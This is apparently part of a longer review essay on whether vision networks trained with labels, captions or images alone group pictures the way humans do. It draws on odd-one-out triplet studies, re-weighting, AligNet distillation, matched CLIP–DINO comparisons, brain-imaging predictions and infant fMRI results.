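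Every version that Moutakanni and colleagues trained also kept the cropping, which relies on the assumption that the parts of a photograph belong together, and their 142 million pictures were the curated set made for DINOv2. Orhan and Lake avoided composed photographs but kept the colour changes, while Moutakanni and colleagues dropped the colour changes but used composed photographs. A network trained on head-camera video with crops alone would avoid both influences. It would still learn from homes full of furniture, toys and picture books, which people designed with their own categories in mind.

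## Does the answer depend on how likeness is measured?

Accuracy on ImageNet's labels, which Moutakanni and colleagues used to compare augmentations, is a poor predictor of how closely a network matches human judgments. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured both for a wide range of networks and found a correlation of only 0.10. A large version of CLIP got more of ImageNet's labels right than AlexNet (83.9% against 56.5%) but matched people's choices on fewer of the odd-one-out triplets from THINGS (46.7% against 50.5%). Linear re-weighting raised both networks' scores on the triplets, and CLIP's became the higher (60.6% against 53.8%).

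Networks trained with the same loss matched people about equally well whatever their architecture, even though their accuracy on ImageNet varied a lot. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Changing the loss did make a difference, even among networks with the same architecture. SimCLR and a similar contrastive method matched people better than three self-supervised methods that do not contrast different pictures, although those three had higher accuracy on ImageNet.

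The training data mattered too. After re-weighting, the image-text models and one label-supervised model scored between 60% and 61.5%, better than any network trained on ImageNet. That label-supervised model was trained on about three billion pictures with roughly 30,000 category names, so models can reach this level with labels instead of captions. The image-text models scored about the same as one another, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore suspect that more pictures alone won't close the gap to the noise ceiling of 67%.

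### How re-weighting can reverse a ranking

A network may contain a feature that people rely on but give it too little weight, or it may lack the feature. Raw scores don't distinguish these cases. Suppose two networks each describe a picture with two numbers. In both networks, the first number records how green the picture is. The second records whether the picture shows an animal in network A, and whether it shows fur in network B.

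| Picture | Network A (animal, green) | Network B (fur, green) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Cat indoors | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Lizard on a leaf | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Fern | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |

Given the dog, the cat and the fern, people would pick the fern as the odd one out. Network A's dot products are 1 for the dog and the cat, 9 for the dog and the fern, and 0 for the cat and the fern, so its odd one out is the cat. Network B's dot products for the same pairs are 9, 1 and 0, so its odd one out is the fern, which matches people's choice. When the lizard replaces the dog, both networks wrongly pick the cat. Network B therefore gets one of the two triplets right, and network A gets neither.

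Multiplying A's animal number by 3 and dividing its green number by 3 changes its products to 9, 1 and 0 for both triplets, so A gets both right. This works because A already had the right feature, but with the wrong weight. No re-weighting can do the same for B, which lacks that feature. Its lists for the lizard and the fern are identical and will stay identical under any linear map.

The lizard example comes from a 2025 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which found that a label-supervised network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

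In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) examined the weights in a real network more directly. They generated 20 million odd-one-out answers from VGG-16, a label-supervised network. They then fitted a short list of non-negative numbers to each picture, using the same method for the network's answers as for people's. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters judged what each dimension captured, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being related to food. The network had many more dimensions that were visual, such as being round or green, or that mixed visual properties with meaning. CLIP was also biased towards visual dimensions, but less strongly.

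Dimensions that looked equivalent in the network and in people also turned out to differ. The network's closest match to the human "animal" dimension had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people picked the same odd one out but relied on very different dimensions, so a high odd-one-out score can overstate how similar the representations are.

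### Raw and re-weighted scores

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared vision transformers of the same architecture and size (ViT-B) that were trained differently. SigLIP is an image-text model much like CLIP. The percentages measure agreement with people on THINGS triplets.

| Model | Training | Raw | Re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet with labels | 34.9% | 45.5% |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text from the web | 43.2% | 61.5% |
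| DINO | ImageNet without labels | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 | A larger curated collection, no labels | 51.2% | 60.5% |

The self-supervised DINOv2 is eight points ahead of SigLIP on raw scores but one point behind after re-weighting. The same reversal occurred with 118 pictures that 20 people had arranged on a screen. DINOv2's similarities correlated with people's at 0.49 and SigLIP's at 0.28 before re-weighting, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 afterward. The weights came from THINGS alone, so they were not tailored to these pictures.

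SigLIP is therefore like network A: it had already computed most of the features people use, but other features had too much weight. This may be because captions mention many things besides the kind of object, including places, colours and brands, and an image-text model has to represent them all. The second column of scores supports the view that captions teach a network human-like features, but the first counts against the view that they also teach human-like weights.

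ViT-B's raw score of 34.9% is barely above chance, although AlexNet, which also learned from ImageNet's labels, scored 50.5% in the 2022 comparison. Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring method. In 2022, a label-supervised network could be scored on its last layer, which has one output for each category name. That layer usually did better in networks trained with the ordinary label loss, perhaps because a picture of a leopard also produces a fairly high output for "jaguar". In 2025, the researchers used only the layer before it.

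They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, which does not correct for how large the numbers in a list are. A dog represented as (2, 1) has a dot product of 5 with an identical dog but 8 with a chair at (1, 6), so the chair would count as more similar. AlexNet scored higher than CLIP under the 2022 scoring, before re-weighting. SigLIP scored higher than all three label-supervised transformers in the comparison under the 2025 scoring.

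The re-weighted score for ViT-B may also be too low, because the penalty in the 2025 method limits how far the map can correct a badly organised network. The less restricted 2022 map brought even AlexNet to 53.8%.

The ranking of models also depends on which objects are compared. Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the triplets by the property that made two of the objects alike. On vehicles, before re-weighting, some label-supervised networks did best and image-text models were among the worst. On one group of animal triplets, image-text models did well and networks trained on ImageNet did worst. An average over all triplets therefore depends partly on how many vehicles and animals the collection contains.

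### Coarse, fine and class-boundary triplets

THINGS triplets are random, so most compare three quite different things. To test other distinctions, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new set of judgments from 473 people. Coarse triplets show pictures from three categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The pictures came from ImageNet, sampled evenly across 717 broader groups so that dogs and birds would not dominate. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scored a point when it matched the most common answer.

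Each cell below gives the raw score, then the re-weighted score. ViT-L is a larger version of the label-supervised ViT-B. The bottom row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (labels) | 35.5%, 41.8% | 40.8%, 39.3% | 93.7%, 93.3% |
| SigLIP (captions) | 46.9%, 68.2% | 53.4%, 57.7% | 82.0%, 91.3% |
| DINO (images alone) | 52.4%, 57.8% | 62.9%, 60.9% | 90.1%, 88.8% |
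| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57.4%, 66.1% | 57.7%, 55.7% | 89.7%, 90.1% |
| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Among the unmodified models, DINOv2 was the most human-like on coarse triplets, DINO on fine triplets, and ViT-L at class boundaries. Training on labels therefore appears to produce the most human-like categories if only class boundaries are tested, but the least human-like if only coarse triplets are.

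ViT-L's scores are what we would expect from neural collapse, which would preserve the boundaries between categories but remove the differences within them and the relations between them. The class-boundary test also closely resembles ViT-L's training task, which was to sort ImageNet pictures into the same categories.

Re-weighting with THINGS answers helped most on coarse triplets, where it put SigLIP first. On fine triplets, it lowered the scores of both self-supervised models. The weights that suit comparing a dog with a teapot apparently differ from those that suit comparing two dogs, so no single re-weighted score can represent both kinds of comparison.

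Some models in the table score higher than a person does. This is possible because a model only has to predict the majority's choice. If 70% of people would choose one picture in a triplet and 30% another, the majority of five people will choose the first about 84% of the time. A model that always chooses the first picture will match the majority that often, while any one person will choose it only 70% of the time. Models can therefore exceed the human figures, whereas the 67% for THINGS is a ceiling.

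The answer also depends on whether researchers measure likeness from a model's representations or ask the model to judge it. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed the triplets to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that processes both text and pictures, with much the same instructions they gave people. It agreed with people on 61.3% of coarse triplets, more than any unmodified vision model, and on 61.3% of fine ones. Its training included far more text than SigLIP's, which fits the idea that language helps at the coarse level. But the instructions may also have helped, because the prompt specified what to compare and a model like DINOv2 cannot take instructions.

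### Conflicting results at the coarse and fine levels

An earlier report from the same team seems to contradict the Levels results. In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) concluded that image-text models matched people best on coarse triplets, and self-supervised models matched them best on fine and class-boundary triplets.

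Re-weighting probably explains the disagreement at the coarse level. Born and colleagues found that most of their six models matched people poorly at first, so they applied a re-weighting method similar to the 2025 one. If their ranking describes the re-weighted models, it agrees with the 2025 results, where re-weighting moved SigLIP from third place to first in the table's coarse column. Re-weighting doesn't explain why Born and colleagues ranked self-supervised models first at class boundaries, since label-supervised models led there in 2025 both before and after re-weighting. Born and colleagues don't name their models, and they tested only two of each kind, so a different choice of models could have changed the order.

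The harder conflict is at the fine level, where Takahashi and colleagues found that the best CLIP model matched about a quarter of objects correctly and self-supervised models did no better than chance. This is possibly because "fine" means different things in the two studies. In Levels, a fine triplet might contain three photographs of the same breed of dog. Knowing names is little help when all three have the same one, so people have to compare things like pose, colour or setting. Takahashi and colleagues' test required a model to tell apart objects with different names, such as a dog and a wolf.

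Another set of judgments suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Peterson and colleagues had people rate the similarity of pairs of pictures from one broad category, such as animals or furniture, on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings are closer to what Takahashi and colleagues tested, but the self-supervised models still did best. DINO's similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.47, DINOv2's at 0.46 and SigLIP's at 0.33. After re-weighting, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.43, 0.45 and 0.43.

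The choice of models may matter more, since Takahashi and colleagues left out DINO and DINOv2, the self-supervised models that do well here. Their test also requires more accurate distances than a correlation does. Running it on DINOv2 would help show whether the choice of models or the stricter test explains the conflict.

### Adding human judgments to the training

Training the whole network on human answers might do more than re-weighting it. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with the THINGS answers, the networks adapted too closely to the 1,854 pictures in THINGS. In almost every run, they became worse at learning ImageNet's categories from one example each.

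In an example from Lampinen and Greff (2025), *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, most people shown a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. The researchers therefore developed AligNet, which uses a model to imitate people's answers for many more pictures than people have judged.

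AligNet starts from a large version of SigLIP, which the researchers froze and re-weighted to fit the THINGS answers. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. They used this model, the teacher, to sort ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability that each of the three pairs is the most similar. Another network, the student, then learns to give the same probabilities by minimising

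$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p_s\,\log\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

where B is the number of triplets in a batch, $p_s$ is the teacher's probability for a pair in triplet s and $q_s$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 0.80 to the fox and the cat, 0.15 to the fox and the starfish, and 0.05 to the cat and the starfish, while the student gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The loss is 0.54, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were the same. A penalty keeps the student's settings close to their original values so that it does not forget what it has learned.

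Afterwards, the differences between kinds of training nearly disappeared. The students' scores ranged from 59.4% to 62.5% on THINGS and from 65.7% to 68.6% on coarse Levels triplets. ViT-L went from worst to best on the coarse triplets. The students' accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from one example each, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong. They also got better at recognising kinds of category members they had not trained on, such as identifying poodles as dogs after training on Dalmatians.

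Re-weighting alone brought SigLIP and DINOv2 to within two points of their AligNet scores on THINGS, so these two models mainly lacked the right weights. ViT-B went from 45.5% with re-weighting to 60.5% with AligNet, so it must have lacked some of the features or had them in a form that the restricted linear map could not recover. AligNet used the same ImageNet pictures that ViT-B was trained on, so the missing features were available in those pictures, but training on the category names had not led the network to use them.

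It is less clear how much of the improvement came from human judgments. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the teacher before re-weighting, so no human similarity judgments were involved. The percentages again show agreement with people on THINGS.

| Student | Before | Copying the original teacher | Copying the re-weighted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
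| SigLIP (captions) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |

About half of ViT-B's gain came from copying an image-text model that had never been fitted to human judgments. DINOv2's score fell slightly when it copied the same model and improved only when the human judgments were included. ViT-B ended up scoring higher than the original teacher, which scored 44.2%. This may be because each triplet had two pictures from one cluster and one from another, which concentrates the training on broad distinctions.

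Most of the improvement in learning from one example also came from copying the teacher. Adding the human judgments helped further in 80 of 110 comparisons, but by less. The judgments more clearly affected which pictures the network represented as similar. Without them, ViT-B moved pictures of the same category further apart, seemingly because of differences such as colour versus black and white. When 49 people judged the pairs of pictures on which the versions with and without human judgments differed most, all of them agreed more with the version that used human judgments.

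Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the AligNet triplets alone. It matched people on THINGS nearly as well as the other students did, but given one example of each ImageNet category, it recognised only about 27% of pictures, compared with 56% for SigLIP. So a network can learn human-like similarities among broad kinds without becoming very good at recognising objects.

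AligNet can't show whether words were what was missing, because its teacher had learned from captions and the people whose answers changed the teacher's weights knew what the objects were called. Using DINOv2 as the teacher would remove the captions, and it would predict people's answers almost as well (60.5% after re-weighting), but the human judgments would still come from people with a language.

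### Nameable objects and adult judgments

THINGS is biased towards objects with English names, which may favour models trained on English captions because they learned from the same vocabulary. Levels has the same problem, because its pictures come from ImageNet, which people also collected noun by noun, and its participants were adults fluent in English. Takahashi and colleagues point out that people's knowledge of what objects mean may also favour models trained on captions.

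Re-weighting may increase this advantage because it adjusts a model to the same kind of judgments that the test uses. It raised SigLIP's score on THINGS by 18 points and DINOv2's by 9. Some of SigLIP's extra gain could reflect knowledge about named things rather than a more human-like way of grouping what is visible. But the bias can't be overwhelming, because DINOv2 had higher raw scores than SigLIP on both THINGS and the coarse Levels triplets.

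The choice of nouns also affects which similarities a model can learn from the judgments. AligNet improved agreement with people about animals and cars, but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains fewer of those. They also note that similarity judgments may vary between individuals and cultures, which an average cannot capture.

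Even the same person's similarity judgments depend on the context. *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of household items and medical images in different contexts. Vision models trained on the ratings performed very differently depending on the context. There may therefore be no single set of human similarity judgments for a model to match, even for one set of pictures and one group of people.

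Rocks provide a test that depends less on everyday nouns. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's ratings of the visual similarity of 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological types, most of which few people could name. Large models that answered in words, such as GPT-4o, matched the ratings best, followed by the image networks of CLIP-style models and then by label-supervised networks. So models trained on text can still match human judgments better than label-supervised networks when people are judging appearance and the objects have no familiar names.

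Sanders and colleagues then reduced each model's similarities to eight numbers per rock, and rotated and stretched the result to fit the dimensions that underlie people's ratings. All three kinds of model had dimensions close to the human ones for lightness, grain size and shininess. Overall correlations can be low despite this kind of agreement if a model weights the dimensions differently from people. Whether a model appeared to have a dimension also depended on the analysis. GPT-4o's match to the human dimension for red and green hues was 0.32 with eight numbers per rock and 0.80 with ten. The comparison included no self-supervised models, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 would match people's judgments of rocks as well as the models trained with text did.

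## Do words add anything when the images are held fixed?

Most of the image-text models in these comparisons learned from many more pictures than the other models. According to *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original CLIP went through 400 million pictures 32 times in training, and the original DINO went through 1.28 million pictures 300 times. CLIP therefore processed about 33 times as many pictures in total, and about 300 times as many different ones. Its pictures, which came from the web, were also more varied than DINO's, which came from ImageNet. If CLIP matches people better, or predicts brain responses better as Aria Wang and colleagues found, the reason could be its captions, its pictures or both.

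To separate the effect of captions from the effect of images, researchers can train two networks of the same design on the same pictures for the same length of time, and give captions to only one. But the network without captions has to be trained on a different task, so the two networks will differ in more than the captions. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to ignore changes of colour, which CLIP's loss does not require.

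Facebook's SLIP family of nine networks avoids much of this problem. The networks come in three sizes, and all learned from the same 15 million pictures. At each size, one network uses SimCLR's loss, one uses CLIP's and one uses both. Comparing the network that uses both with the SimCLR one shows what captions add when a network still trains on SimCLR's task.

### Brain responses and ratings of pictures

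Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used the SLIP networks to predict functional MRI responses in the visual cortex and people's ratings of how pictures made them feel. With the pictures and the network design fixed, they found no evidence that captions improved the predictions of brain responses, but strong evidence that captions improved the predictions of people's ratings.

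Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, measured the effect on ratings. People had rated 900 photographs for how arousing, pleasant and beautiful they were, and a second collection, which included art, for beauty alone. The researchers predicted the average ratings from each layer of a network with a fitted linear map, as in the brain comparisons. They scored the best layer by the share of explainable variance it accounted for,

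$$\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{\text{split}}$ is the reliability of the ratings, estimated by comparing one half of the raters with the other. For example, label-supervised networks predicted the beauty of the 900 photographs with an average correlation of 0.746, and the reliability was 0.989, which gives a score of 0.57.

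| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| CLIP over SimCLR, small network | 0.041 |
| CLIP and SimCLR, medium network | about 0.01, not significant |
| CLIP over SimCLR, large network | 0.046 |
| Both losses over CLIP alone, large network | 0.121 |
| OpenAI's CLIP over both losses, large network | 0.121 |

Captions alone were therefore only slightly better than SimCLR's task. The combination did much better, and by these figures adding captions to SimCLR raised the large network's score by about 0.17. Each kind of training seems to have taught the network something the other did not. OpenAI's original CLIP scored higher still without SimCLR's task, but it had learned from about 27 times as many pictures. Conwell and colleagues print the same estimate and margin of error for the last two rows, so one of them may be a copying error.

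The effect on ratings may have little to do with categories. Conwell and colleagues (2025) point out that a caption might read "a picture of a beautiful sunset", which gives the network a word for what people were rating. Category labels don't describe feelings, and they made almost no difference. Among networks trained on ImageNet's pictures, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.685 with labels and 0.688 without.

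Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, extended the work on brain responses to 224 models and compared sets of models that differed in only one respect. Models trained contrastively on images alone predicted brain responses about as well as models trained with captions, and the two main designs, convolutional networks and transformers, also did about equally well. The choice of training pictures made the largest and most consistent difference, so CLIP's advantage in predicting brain responses probably comes more from its pictures than from its captions.

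However, many of the 224 models predicted brain responses about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. The researchers suspect that the standard methods are too flexible to tell the models apart. If captions mainly changed how heavily a network weighted features it already had, the fitted maps could hide the change. But the analysis of ratings also used fitted maps and still detected an effect of captions, so such maps don't hide every difference.

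### Predicting the visual cortex from descriptions

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with brain predictions. The study used functional MRI recordings from eight people who looked at 906 photographs of everyday scenes. AI models that process both pictures and text wrote a short description of each photograph, and language models trained only on text turned the descriptions into lists of numbers. The researchers used these lists to predict responses in brain regions selective for faces, bodies and places. The best descriptions predicted these responses almost as well as image networks did, although the participants never saw any descriptions.

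A sentence about a train in the countryside describes what is in the photograph. Such sentences, without the images, seem to be enough to predict most of what these methods can predict in the three regions. So if a network trained with captions predicts these regions well, this may only mean that it represents what the photographs contain, which a network can also learn from images alone.

The comparison included two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each in self-supervised, label-supervised and CLIP versions. Each network's design stayed the same across versions, but the training images did not, because CLIP learned from its own web collection and the label-supervised versions from ImageNet. Bavaresco and colleagues used these networks as a reference point for the descriptions and report no statistical test comparing the versions, so their results don't establish whether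 training with language improves the match to the brain.

The same eight people also arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen by similarity. Some sets of descriptions matched these arrangements more closely than any image network did, including the CLIP versions. As in the 2023 study by Conwell and colleagues, language helped more with predicting people's judgments than their brain responses. People may partly judge similarity by what they would say about a picture.

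Recordings from electrodes inside the brain may be an exception to the finding that training with words doesn't affect how well networks predict brain responses. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used the SLIP networks, among others, and identified roughly one recording site in eight as combining vision and language. But the recordings included responses to language as well as images, and training on text could help predict the responses to language even if words don't influence how people see.

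### CLIP and DINO trained on the same pictures

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same ten million captioned web pictures, but only CLIP received the captions. Both models used the same vision transformer and made 20 passes through the data. The table gives CLIP's accuracy minus DINO's, in percentage points, for the original models and the matched ones, each tested with a simple classifier.

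| Task | Original models | Matched models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's categories | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| Kinds of flower | +6.5 | −2.0 |
| Species of bird | +3.9 | +9.3 |
| Models of car | +19.6 | +20.6 |

With the pictures matched, CLIP lost its lead on ImageNet (65.8% against DINO's 66.4%) and on flowers, so that lead probably came from the original CLIP's larger collection. It kept its lead on cars and increased its lead on birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps a network to make fine distinctions, but the flower result doesn't fit. This may be because captions help most when they regularly name a difference that is hard to see. A seller will usually give a car's make and model, which may show only in the shape of the headlights, whereas many flowers differ plainly in colour and shape.

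The researchers also searched for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. In their examples, CLIP placed pictures close together when they showed the same kind of object or contained the same writing, even in different styles. DINO did so when they had similar colours or styles. The DINO result is surprising because its usual training includes colour changes intended to make colour matter less.

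To check this impression, they measured the average similarity within two small sets of pictures, one of different letters and digits and the other of simple patterns such as grids and dots.

| Pictures | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 |

CLIP kept the letters and digits further apart than DINO did, but it kept the patterns slightly closer together on average, so it was not simply separating all pictures more. This supports the claim that captions make a network more sensitive to writing. The difference for patterns is too small to show much about DINO. Neither set tested whether CLIP groups kinds of object better, so that claim rests on the example pairs.

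### Answering questions about pictures

Liu and colleagues next connected each network to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. They tested each combination on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions, first with Vicuna as the language model and then with the newer Qwen2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | General | Reasoning | Documents and charts | Reading text | Average |
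|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with Vicuna | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| DINO with Vicuna | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| CLIP with Qwen2 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| DINO with Qwen2 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, CLIP had a clear advantage only in reading text, such as book covers and signs, where it led by 7.5 points. With Qwen2, that lead fell to 3.8 points, but CLIP also led by 3.9 points on general questions. So captions gave CLIP something useful beyond reading, but it helped with only one of the two language models.

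Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's untrained text network with a frozen copy of Vicuna, which had already learned from a great deal of text. The average question-answering score fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.5%. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's didn't help either (40.8%). If image-text models get their categories from relations among words, a text network that had already learned those relations might be expected to raise the score. Question answering is an indirect test of categories, but these results give no sign that more knowledge of words would have improved CLIP.

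### Two billion pictures without their captions

Ten million pictures is a small collection by current standards, and captions might matter less with more data. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* with two billion pictures from MetaCLIP, a collection made for training CLIP models. They trained CLIP models on the pictures with their text, and used DINOv2's method to train other networks, called Web-DINO, on the pictures alone. The networks had one to seven billion adjustable settings. They then compared Web-DINO with CLIP on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

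CLIP did better at the smaller sizes but stopped improving at about three billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving, and its average score passed CLIP's at five billion. It was weakest on text and charts, but its largest version caught up with CLIP there too after processing eight billion images, counting repeats. Networks trained with the same method on ImageNet, a smaller and less varied collection, did worse and did not improve with size.

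These results suggest that captions help a network learn certain features sooner, but that a large enough network can learn many of the same features without them. Fan and colleagues also used Huh and colleagues' measure of whether pictures have the same neighbours in a vision model as their captions have in a language model. Web-DINO matched language models more closely than the original DINOv2 did, and processing more pictures improved the match further.

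Much of this may come from text inside the images. Gjølbye and colleagues found that some self-supervised models can partly understand such text. Fan and colleagues tested its effect by training a Web-DINO network with two billion parameters only on images that contained text, and then another only on charts, tables and documents. Every network processed two billion images in total, so those trained on the smaller collections processed the same images many times.

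| Model and training pictures | Average | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures with captions | 53.0% | 36.1% |
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Web-DINO, the 50.3% that contain text | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| Web-DINO, the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 53.7% | 40.4% |

Web-DINO trained on about 26 million pictures of charts and documents did better than CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures. But Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the selected pictures, so the images differ between the last two rows. They also selected the pictures using a model that had learned from both text and pictures, so language influenced which images Web-DINO learned from, even though it received no captions.

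Language also influenced which pictures were in the full collection, because MetaCLIP includes only pictures paired with text. It will therefore have few pictures that nobody thought worth describing. The comparison with CLIP is still fair, because both models learned from the same pictures. But it can't show that a network would learn the same categories from pictures gathered without any text. Fan and colleagues leave uncurated collections to future work.

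### What the matched comparisons leave uncontrolled

Even when the images are held fixed, the effect of adding captions depends on the captions' quality. In an early comparison of this kind, *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP beat image-only training when the collection was large enough and its captions were descriptive and consistent. Under those conditions, image-only methods could not catch up even with more images. When the conditions did not hold, captions could make the network worse. If one owner captions a photograph "my dog in the snow" and another captions a similar one "best day ever!", CLIP has to learn two unrelated descriptions for much the same scene. A small effect of captions in one collection therefore doesn't rule out a large effect in another.

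Identical training settings can also make a comparison unfair. Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate and 20 passes through the data, whereas DINO's original training made 300 passes through a smaller collection. If DINO needs more passes than CLIP, the matched comparison underestimates what it can learn from ten million pictures. Network size matters too. Fan and colleagues found that CLIP led among small networks and Web-DINO among large ones. The effect of captions may therefore depend on how long the networks are trained and how large they are.

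The larger limitation is that both studies relied mainly on accuracy, which is weak evidence of which pictures the network treats as similar on its own.

For people's similarity judgments, the best comparisons with the images fixed use ImageNet and its labels. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the 1,000 names seem to have made the match worse, since DINO did better than the label-supervised network before re-weighting. But the eight broad classes that Mehta and Bonner used instead improved the match. They attribute this to the network clustering pictures into broad domains that matter for people's behaviour. So labels can help or harm the match, depending on which differences they mark. Giving the SLIP networks the odd-one-out task would directly test captions in the same way.

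### Adding pictures to a language model

The reverse experiment starts with a model trained only on text and tests whether pictures change its categories. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese et al., 2025) compared seven language models with versions trained further on pictures and text. It tested the models' knowledge of taxonomy, meaning which categories belong to which broader ones, such as that dogs are mammals and mammals are animals.

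In the main test, each model read a description of a scene, with no picture, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. If the scene contained a dog, for example, the model might have to say whether it contained an animal. Every question came with four others in which something unrelated replaced the right category, and the model scored a point only if it answered all five correctly. Random guessing would earn a point about 3% of the time. The version trained with pictures did better in six of the seven pairs.

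Training with pictures apparently left the models' taxonomy almost unchanged but made them better at using it to answer questions about a scene. When Qin and colleagues asked about the categories directly, with questions such as whether a cat is an animal, both versions did about equally well in most pairs. The similarities between internal representations of different concepts correlated at 0.95 or more across the two versions of a model, and both versions matched WordNet's hierarchy about equally well, with correlations of around 0.4.

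So text alone can teach a model that dogs are animals, much as pictures alone can teach a network to put dogs near other animals. But the models in this experiment saw pictures only after they had learned their categories from a very large amount of text. A model trained on both from the start might organise its categories differently. Appearance may also matter, because early results suggested that the versions trained with pictures did especially well when members of the narrow and broad categories look alike.

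## Do infants, animals and brain-injured adults share the categories?

The adults who supplied the similarity judgments had all used words for years, so their answers can't show how vision would group things without words. Infants and animals can provide better evidence. If a creature without language groups things as adults do, words aren't necessary for that grouping, though they may still strengthen it in adults. Such a match doesn't show that the creature learned the grouping from what it saw, because evolution may have built it into the brain. If the creature groups things differently, the lack of words could be the cause, but an infant also has poorer eyesight and less experience than an adult, and a laboratory monkey has a different brain and has seen much less of the world.

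### Two-month-old infants

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, used functional MRI to scan 130 awake infants at about two months old and 65 at nine months. They discarded recordings with too much head movement, which left 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds to compare with 17 adults. The infants saw 36 pictures, three each of 12 kinds of thing: cats, birds, crabs, squirrels, rubber ducks, food, dishes, towels, trees, fences, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. Each picture doubled in size while on the screen to keep the infants interested.

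The researchers built a similarity table from the brain responses, averaged over many pairs of infants, and correlated it with simple hypothetical tables, such as one in which all animals are alike and differ from everything else. But animals might produce similar responses only because they share a shape or a colour. The researchers therefore used partial correlations, which remove whatever other features can account for. With one other feature, such as colour, the formula is

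$$r_{BA\cdot C}=\frac{r_{BA}-r_{BC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}$$

where B is the brain's table, A the table for animals and C the table for colour. Suppose the brain's table correlates at 0.3 with the one for animals and 0.4 with the one for colour, and those two correlate with each other at 0.5. The partial correlation is then 0.13. If the first correlation had been 0.2, the partial correlation would have been zero, and colour could have explained the whole match. O’Doherty and colleagues controlled for four features at once: colour, size, elongation and compactness.

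The table gives the partial correlations for the ventral visual cortex, which lies on the underside of the brain and handles the later stages of object recognition.

| Distinction | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small inanimate object | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Both distinctions were present but weak at two months. Different pictures of the same kind of thing also produced more similar responses than pictures of different kinds. Infants' looking behaviour doesn't reveal a distinction between animate and inanimate things until they are about ten months old, so the brain seems to make it well before then. At every age, responses to the rubber ducks were grouped with responses to animals. Adults know that a rubber duck isn't alive, so the grouping in this region apparently depends more on appearance than on knowledge.

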